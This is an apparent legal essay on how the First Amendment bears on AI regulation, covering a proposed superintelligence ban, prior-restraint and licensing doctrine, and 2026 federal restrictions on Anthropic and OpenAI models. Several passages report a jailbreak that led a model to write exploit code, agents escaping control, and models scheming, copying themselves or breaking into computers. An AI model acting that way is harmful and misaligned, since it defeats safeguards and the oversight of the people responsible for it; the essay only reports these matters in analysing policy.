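The bill also outlaws any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Several of these traits involve conduct, such as hacking into computers or modifying the system's own functions. Others depend more on what the system tells people. A system can "uplift" the design of a biological weapon solely by explaining how to do it, and AI systems usually deceive people with words. A developer could cite *Holder*, the terrorism case, to argue that banning these two traits restricts speech. The government could reply that the bill bans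 a system for its abilities, whether or not it ever uses them.

It also matters which acts a law bans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system covered by the ban, even internally. The bans on possession and deployment could reach a professor who downloads published weights to study them. If courts treat weights as machinery, as Mark and Scher expect, the professor has broken a rule about dangerous equipment, but if courts treat them as speech, the law forbids owning a kind of document.

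The sponsors' summary mentions no ban on publishing research papers. But the first trait on the bill's list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, so the bill would take a tool away from researchers. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and commercial research perhaps less strongly. Scientists could still study the subject and publish what they learn without the tool. Federal law already limits which laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens, although the comparison is imperfect because researchers can also use AI to write papers. The bill would raise a greater speech problem if prosecutors read "develop" to include writing and sharing a training algorithm.

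Reason mainly objects that the bill is too broad. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. By their account, then, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People might dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

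This argument is more about overreach and vagueness than free speech, but it would matter in a speech case. Courts require more precision from laws that affect speech, because people who can't tell what a law prohibits tend to avoid lawful speech too. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. On that point, the bill is easier to defend than the ordinance in *Smith*, the bookseller case.

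Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reported, and praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. His comments address the charge that the bill would stop the whole industry, but not the charge that it would outlaw models people use now. The sponsors may well intend to outlaw those models, since they cite what current models can do as the reason to act. In November, Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. The existing bill uses that term once and never defines it, according to Reason. A narrow bill with a clear definition would leave out the traits that depend on what a model tells people, so it would be easier to defend as a conduct rule.

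In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written before the sponsors had released the bill's text, the AI researcher Gary Marcus opposed a permanent, unilateral ban, though he supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause. A temporary measure would also be easier to defend in court, because it would burden less speech and give the government a chance to show that its evidence still held.

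### If courts ruled out control over use

If the Supreme Court held that any use of an LLM is expressive speech, the government couldn't control what people do with a model once it exists. Such a ruling is unlikely, and it might not leave AI any freer. A government that considered advanced models dangerous would probably try to stop companies from training them instead. If it couldn't do that, it could limit who may obtain a model or the hardware needed to run one.

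In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. A building moratorium doesn't depend on what a model produces, so it is easier to defend against a speech claim than a restriction on outputs. It is also much cruder, because a shortage of data centers could raise computing costs for hospitals, newspapers and everyone else, while a rule requiring models to refuse certain requests might block one kind of chemistry answer.

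AI companies have a practical reason to be careful about the precedent they seek, because a ruling that protected only outputs would push lawmakers toward regulating training and hardware. A ruling that also protected training, as Paradis's theory might, would leave lawmakers fewer alternatives, but they could still regulate chips, electricity and buildings.

The prediction assumes that legislators will accept the drawbacks of a blunter rule, and they may not. A ban on weapons instructions inconveniences few voters, while a moratorium on data centers would anger construction workers, cloud customers and towns that want the tax revenue. The Supreme Court relied on this kind of political resistance in *Minneapolis Star* when it preferred general taxes to special ones. Strong speech protection could therefore lead to harsher controls on AI, or to none at all if the harsher ones can't pass.

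## Licensing and testing before release as prior restraint

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company would need a charter to build advanced AI and an approval to release it. No safety rule is more exposed to a speech challenge than a permission requirement. A licensing law lets an official decide, model by model, what the public may use, whereas a developer under a cap on computing power knows in advance what it may not do. If a court treats a model or its output as speech, that official looks like a censor, and the case starts with a presumption against the government. The federal government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models has made the question practical.

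Courts review an order against a particular publication much more strictly than a well-designed permit system, so whether an AI approval law would survive a challenge depends heavily on which it resembles.

### Orders against a publication

The presumption against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against the Saturday Press, a Minneapolis paper that had accused the police chief and other officials, over nine issues, of corruption or of tolerating gangsters. The trial judge barred its owner, Jay Near, from ever publishing such a paper again. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, explaining that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel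 afterwards.

Near could have escaped the ban by proving that the charges were true and that he had published them with good motives. The Court said this defense didn't save the law. It reasoned that if a legislature could make publishers prove this to a judge, it could also make them prove it to an administrator, and complete censorship would be one step away. A law that makes a developer prove to an agency that its model is safe has a similar structure. The Court left narrow exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

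Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified history of decisions about Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints, so lawyers look to the justices' separate opinions for reasons. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the government about some of the documents, but couldn't say that publishing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan wrote that "surmise or conjecture" could never justify an order against publication. Justice Byron White stressed that Congress had not authorized such an order, and warned the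 newspapers that the government might still prosecute them after publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government did get an order against publication. The Progressive, a magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret," by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who said the information was already public. A federal trial judge, Robert Warren, blocked the technical parts of the article. He conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in its research. Only five countries then had hydrogen bombs. Unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons. Warren also reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but a wrong ruling against the government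 could lead to a nuclear war, which no later court could correct.

This reasoning would help a government that wanted to stop the release of an AI model, because it too would argue that the model could speed up a weapons program. However, the ruling is a weak precedent because no higher court reviewed it before the case ended. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of First Amendment law, describes how the government's case fell apart. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that gave the secret away. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up after another newspaper printed a private citizen's letter disclosing the secret. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and The Progressive ran the article in November.

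Model weights raise the same practical problem, because no court can recall files that thousands of people have copied. That gives a regulator a reason to review a model before its release. But an order against one developer accomplishes little if others are about to publish an equally capable model.

### Permit systems

A government may sometimes require people to get permission before they speak. The leading case on the procedures it must follow is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner showed a film, *Revenge at Daybreak*, without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state prosecuted him, though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court let him challenge the licensing scheme even though he had never applied for a license, and it overturned his conviction. An AI developer could use the same rule to sue as soon as a licensing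 law took effect.

The Court objected to the procedure that followed submission, not to the requirement that theaters submit films in advance. The censorship board had no deadline for deciding. A theater owner whose film was rejected had to sue and persuade a judge that the Constitution protected it, and nobody could show the film in the meantime. One earlier film was cleared on appeal only after six months. Maryland's highest court had also overruled the board in every reported case, so the board had been delaying films that the state had no right to ban.

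Under *Freedman*, the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and must either license it or go to court within a short, fixed time. Any ban before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. The Supreme Court applied these requirements strictly in 1968, rejecting an ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days of administrative process before a film reached a court.

A quick decision does little to protect speakers if the official can decide for any reason. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a city let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property, on any terms the mayor considered necessary and reasonable. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the ordinance didn't limit what those reasons could be. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because a mayor with that much discretion could punish a newspaper for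 its coverage, and the newspaper would struggle to prove it.

The Court set an easier rule for content-neutral permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required permits for park events of more than 50 people and had refused one to a group that wanted to legalize marijuana. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on 13 listed grounds, according to MTSU. The Court unanimously upheld the ordinance without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials can check whether two groups have booked the same lawn without knowing what either group will say. They must still follow adequate standards, and a court must be able to review their decisions.

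### Mark and Scher's two predictions

Mark and Scher apply this law to two policies and expect very different results. Under approval regulation, a developer would need an agency's clearance before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it over the internet. Under research classification, the government could declare some AI research secret, including work at private companies and universities.

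Mark and Scher expect courts to judge approval regulation by the law on permits, which they call administrative prior restraint, and probably to uphold it. An approval system gives each developer a route to release, whereas a flat moratorium would look more like an order against publication. Drawing on *Freedman* and related cases, they list four safeguards an approval system would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. *Thomas* requires clear standards and court review even for a content-neutral system, so they go too far in saying that such a system could do without these safeguards.

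Mark and Scher think much of the review could be content-neutral because safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power. They cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, as an example of censorship, but argue that keeping a model from giving out bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct.

They also note that courts have often upheld restrictions on software. In one of their examples, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court let the government require the seller of a trading program to register. The program issued buy and sell signals, and the seller urged customers to follow them automatically. That makes the case a better precedent for AI agents than for chatbots, whose users usually read an answer and decide what to do with it.

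Mark and Scher offer an alternative to the conduct argument. They accept that a court might find the biological tests content-based and apply strict scrutiny, but they think a narrow rule could survive it. They advise modeling the tests on the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish, which would help the government show that it was targeting specific dangers.

Mark and Scher are much less confident about classification, because they expect the First Amendment to protect research papers. Marking a paper "secret" doesn't restrain anyone by itself. But if the government went to court to stop its publication, it would be seeking what they call a classic prior restraint and would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

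For nuclear weapons, the government could point to the destruction they had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence. The government can now cite events such as the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, but it would still have to connect a particular paper to a particular disaster.

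The standard is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest. They attribute the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test to the Supreme Court, but it comes from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, an opinion only Justice White joined. A later court could choose a softer test or Justice Brennan's, which was at least as strict as Stewart's.

### What a model reviewer judges

Mark and Scher's prediction about approvals depends heavily on *Freedman*, and that case may help the government less than they expect. Brennan, who wrote the *Freedman* opinion, explained in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* rests on the rule that obscenity is unprotected. Good procedures help a court separate an obscene film, which a state may ban, from a lawful one, but they don't allow the state to ban the lawful film, however quickly it acts. If the First Amendment fully protects a model's answers,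 an agency that followed every procedural rule could still refuse a license only if an exception to that protection covered the dangerous answers or its reason for refusing passed strict scrutiny.

An opponent would also argue that a reviewer judges what the model can say. A parks official can process an application without hearing the speech, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a model can help make a nerve agent has to ask it and read the answer. That is much closer to what Maryland's censors did when they watched a film. Calling the subject of the test a "capability" does little to answer this objection, since a model that only writes text has few capabilities apart from what it can write. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw for such models.

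Refusing to license a model would also suppress more speech than banning a film. The censors blocked one finished work, while an agency that refused a model because of one dangerous ability would also block all the model's harmless answers. The developer could retrain the model and apply again, but retraining can change more than the agency intended. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them more malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They also cite evidence that safety training can increase a model's political bias. A rule that never mentions politics could therefore change how a model discusses politics, though Mark and Scher expect these side effects to shrink as researchers learn more about training.

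The prior restraint objection is weaker when reviewers test what a model does. They can put an agent on an isolated network and watch whether it breaks into another computer or copies itself, without judging any message it sends to a person. Congress could put these tests in a separate part of the statute from tests of whether a model gives advice about weapons, so that the agent tests could survive if a court struck down the advice tests.

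### Licenses for drugs, aircraft and reactors

Mark and Scher take their models for AI approval from three federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a drug from early research through human trials and monitors it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of a reactor.

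All of these licenses require permission in advance, yet companies rarely call them censorship. A pill doesn't express an idea, and an inspector can check whether a wing is strong enough without judging anyone's opinions. In *Lakewood*, the Court gave building permits as an example of licensing that carries little danger of censorship, although a city could abuse them by refusing to let an unpopular newspaper build a printing plant.

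Speech claims do arise when the FDA regulates words. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down limits on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix to order, but it did not extend speech protection to the drugs themselves.

AI systems fall on both sides of that line. Requiring approval for an AI autopilot would raise about the same speech problems as requiring it for any other autopilot. A general chatbot is different because its output is mostly text. The comparison therefore supports Mark and Scher's argument for licensing more strongly when the AI operates equipment than when it answers questions.

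### An approval statute, before and after repair

Suppose Congress passed a law barring anyone from releasing a frontier model until the Secretary of Commerce finds that the developer has shown it to be "safe and in the public interest." A developer who is refused may appeal, but may not release the model during the appeal.

Courts would probably strike down this law if the First Amendment covered the model. A Secretary who disliked how a model described the president's record could leave the application unanswered until after an election. Almost any reason for refusing the application would fit the words "public interest," so a judge would have trouble telling a safety decision from a political one.

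| Check | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | The agency has 30 days to approve the model or sue; if it does neither, the developer may release |
| Standard | "Safe and in the public interest" | A short list of dangerous abilities, measured by published tests; the agency may not consider the model's opinions |
| Burden of proof | The developer must prove safety | The developer hands over the model and its test results; the agency must prove the danger |
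| Court review | The developer must appeal, and the model stays off the market | The agency must ask a judge to stop the release; any temporary hold expires on a fixed date |

Thirty days may be too short to test a complex model. But the Court in *Freedman* allowed for differences between industries and suggested that distributors could submit films well before opening night. A developer could likewise submit a model while still testing it. The statute would then have to specify how much the model could change before the developer had to resubmit it.

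Mark and Scher describe approval regulation as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety, but the safeguards they list put the burden of proof on the government. The repaired statute addresses this tension by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to prove its case.

A court might not insist on that. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have let the city require the applicant to file the lawsuit and bear the burden of proof. They reasoned that the city wasn't judging particular films or books, and that an owner whose whole business was at stake had a strong incentive to sue. A large AI company has the same incentive, but a university laboratory that gives its model away may not. An agency that reads a model's answers is also judging content more directly than Dallas was.

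Clear standards are hard to reconcile with fast rulemaking. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from public comment and several other rulemaking steps, because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules. They say one paperwork clearance alone can take up to 208 days. But an agency that could rewrite its tests every few months without public comment would have some of the discretion that *Lakewood* forbids. Congress could reduce the problem by listing the dangers in the statute and letting the agency update only how it measures them.

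The law would also need a rule for emergencies. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government suspend a dangerous model's license before a full hearing, much as officials may seize diseased food. The food cases concerned property rather than speech, so a developer would argue that the suspension can last only for the brief, fixed period that *Freedman* allows.

These changes would remove the procedural objections, but the agency would still have to defend each item on its list of dangerous abilities. "Explains how to make a nerve agent" would be harder to defend than "breaks into computers without instructions."

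### Testing without a veto

Congress could instead require developers to test their models before release, record the results and send them to an agency that has no power to block the release. Carmakers in the United States work under a similar system. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and don't need government approval before selling them.

A duty to test before release is much less like a prior restraint than a licensing requirement is. The developer may have to wait until it finishes the tests, but it controls the schedule, and no official can block a model because of the opinions it expresses. The developer could still object to the delay and cost, or argue that a duty to report results compels it to speak, but these objections would not trigger the presumption against prior restraints from *Near*.

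A duty to test and report becomes a license if the developer must wait for the agency to "accept" its report, or if the agency can keep ordering more tests, because either wording lets the agency block the release. A law might also forbid the release of any model that fails a test. Such a law controls output if the test measures the content of the model's output, though it creates no censor, since the developer reads its own results. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers certify their own compliance.

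If an agency without veto power learned that a model can help build a weapon, it could not block the release itself. It could ask a judge to block the release if Congress had authorized such suits. If the judge treated the model as speech, the government would face the heavy presumption against prior restraint applied in the Pentagon Papers case, but it would have the developer's own test results as evidence.

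## Federal restrictions on frontier models in 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring approval of AI models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration achieved much of the same effect without one. Its export-control letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and its request led OpenAI to withhold a third from most customers for nearly two weeks.

### The order and the letter

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners,"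 and officials would help choose those partners.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. As an essay in Just Security pointed out, Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a system without statutory authority.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by teiss.

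Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to export either model or to let any foreign national use one, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

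The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. It added that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered Fable's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

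### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction, but only for Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved organizations.

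According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to let officials test important new models before broad release.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic calls this kind of overblocking a "safety margin," and it resembles the buffer zone that Salib fears a court would strike down. The government got a wider margin by negotiating, and no judge reviewed it.

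On June 25, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

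The broad release followed on July 9. Axios had reported that the administration gave OpenAI permission to proceed, but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, however, Lutnick had announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

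According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

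In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department controlled the models through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The department often uses them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before used one to stop people from using an AI model.

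Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person, so a Canadian programmer needed a license too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using this rule so broadly.

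The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the section's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony concerned how the bureau issues "is informed" letters, so it doesn't establish what the emerging-technology section requires.

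The government's hardest problem is that Anthropic didn't send its models anywhere. Customers send requests to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and return answers, so the weights stay in place. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau advised that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

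The government has two possible answers. First, Commerce could argue that remote access gives away the technology itself, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument, because the export rules allow companies to give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

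The second answer, from Rozenshtein, is that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as "technology", which export law defines to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and did not identify any dangerous outputs. A narrower letter would fit the export rules better, but it would face a stronger free speech objection because it would restrict outputs according to their content.

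### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment, a statute Congress passed in 1988 and later widened, bars the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it when they blocked parts of Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials is less useful here because it limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Lutnick relied on the export statute instead. Sanctions officials also apply the exemption only to materials that already exist, such as a finished film, whereas a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. The export rules have their own exception for widely available software, which *Harvard Law Review* describes as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the restrictions.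 A judge would have to decide whether that exception covers a model that people can use but can't copy.

### The First Amendment objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s, it helped bring the *Bernstein* case against export controls on encryption software. It argues that limits on AI models raise the same concern, because code is speech and people need good software to express themselves. It also argues that the government singled out Anthropic and did not restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

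*Bernstein* is an imperfect precedent for this episode. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish source code that other people could read, but Anthropic published neither Fable's code nor its weights. If Anthropic or its customers had a speech claim, it was mainly about Fable's answers.

American users have a more promising claim. They can cite *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, for a right to receive information. The government would reply that it restricted only foreigners, and that Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), when it struck down a federal law against showing indecent material to minors online. Most websites had no practical way to check ages, so the law would have kept lawful material from adults. The letter also covered foreign students and workers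 in the United States, who have speech rights too.

If a court treated the letter as a limit on speech, the government would have trouble defending it even under intermediate scrutiny. Protecting computers from attack is an important interest, but withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone if many other models could produce the same exploit, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. The letter also lacked the deadline, standards and prompt court review that *Freedman* requires of a censor.

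Anthropic may also have a retaliation claim because the government chose it as the target. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export letter as further proof that cutting off Anthropic had been right. A court would still have to distinguish any intent to punish the company from real fear of the jailbreak.

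### A customer sues

Anthropic disputed the letter in public but did not challenge it in court. On June 23, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the directive, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada.

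Legion alleges that the government exceeded its powers under the export statute, the emergency powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists these claims but no First Amendment claim. Legion invokes free speech values indirectly, by arguing that Fable's output counts as informational material.

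The export claim looks the strongest, since it depends on whether remote access is an export. Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which weakens the third claim. That exemption gives future plaintiffs a reason to add a First Amendment claim, because courts rarely read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. It is unclear whether the company has pursued the case since. The government can argue that the suit is moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. Legion could answer that officials who voluntarily stop a challenged practice must show that they won't resume it. Kessler's testimony would help Legion on this point. Asked in July what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward, Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to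 limit the dissemination of the models."

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has called for plaintiffs outside the AI labs to bring test cases. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the executive order had really created an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

An outside plaintiff has less to lose than a lab. When Legion sued, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed the government to restore its best models. The company's only comment on the suit was that it was "grateful to the administration." But a customer who sues must rely on the right to receive information, which is more contested than a speaker's own right to speak.

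### Requests that sound like orders

OpenAI received only a request, and the First Amendment allows officials to make requests. The line between persuasion and coercion comes from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief insurance regulator, told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit proceed. It explained that officials may criticize a group and urge companies to stop doing business with it, but may not threaten those companies to punish or suppress the group's speech.

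Judges distinguish a threat from a request by considering the official's words, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the words as a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences. Context would help a plaintiff in OpenAI's position. The administration had just forced the models of a competitor, Anthropic, off the market. In September, Lutnick praised Anthropic in terms that suggest obedience, saying "They've done what we asked" and "They're back on the right side" in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

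A lawsuit would still face several obstacles. A judge would have to find that releasing a model is speech and that officials were trying to suppress it. The NRA alleged that Vullo wanted to suppress its political advocacy, whereas the White House said it was worried about hacking. OpenAI also described the limit as voluntary, which makes coercion harder to prove.

If a customer sued instead, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be an obstacle. Social media users complained that federal officials had pressed companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the users couldn't show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the harm. GPT-5.6 customers would have better evidence, since OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. But the limit lasted 13 days, and few lawsuits make much progress in that time.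 Winning damages is also difficult. In 2025, an appeals court held Vullo immune from the NRA's claim because earlier cases had not made clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

Officials could make the same kind of request about research. Suppose the NSA asked an AI lab not to publish a weakness its researchers had found in a common encryption method. The free speech claim would be stronger than for Fable, because mathematical findings written for publication are much closer to Bernstein's code. If the NSA went to court to stop publication, it would face the heavy presumption against prior restraint that defeated the government in the Pentagon Papers case. It would avoid that presumption as long as it only asked. The lab might also have its own good reasons to keep the details private, since publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

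### Asking Congress to define the power

Several of the administration's critics want the government to be able to block dangerous models but object to how the administration acted. Anthropic, for example, supported a power to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a procedure.

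Conner made the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner argues that Congress should let the president restrict a model temporarily, but should also require disclosure, give developers access to a court and perhaps reserve the power to override the decision. Conner's main worry is political abuse. Under secret rules, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner does not allege that either has happened.

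The government has a fair reason to keep some details secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers what to look for and help developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold of computing power or ability that triggers a review, so that developers would at least know whether the rules apply to them.

Such a law would be easier to challenge than anything the administration did in 2026. Opponents could read it, sue before it took effect and ask a judge to block it everywhere it restricts speech. Lutnick's letter was private, named one company and lasted 18 days, and the White House can describe its dealings with OpenAI as a conversation. Little evidence suggests that free speech law restrained the government. Officials took care to call the review voluntary, but they had no licensing statute, which explains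 their caution at least as well as the First Amendment does. Fable came back because Anthropic negotiated, and no court ruled on whether the model's answers were speech.

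## Whether preventing catastrophe would justify restricting speech

The government lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos before any judge had to weigh the danger those models posed. If the First Amendment protects a model's answers or its release, a judge in a future case would have to weigh that kind of danger, and the government could still win. Under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, the outcome depends on the interest behind the law, the evidence of danger, how well the law fits the danger, and the alternatives. The two standards differ in how much the government must prove on each point.

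The government could easily show that it has a compelling interest in preventing catastrophe. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), both sides agreed that fighting terrorism was "an urgent objective of the highest order," and a court would surely regard preventing a man-made pandemic the same way. A general appeal to "AI safety" would be weaker. Under strict scrutiny the government must identify an actual problem that needs solving, so most of the argument would be about evidence.

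### Proof of harm, or a reasonable prediction

California once banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny. California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing psychological studies. Scalia answered that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

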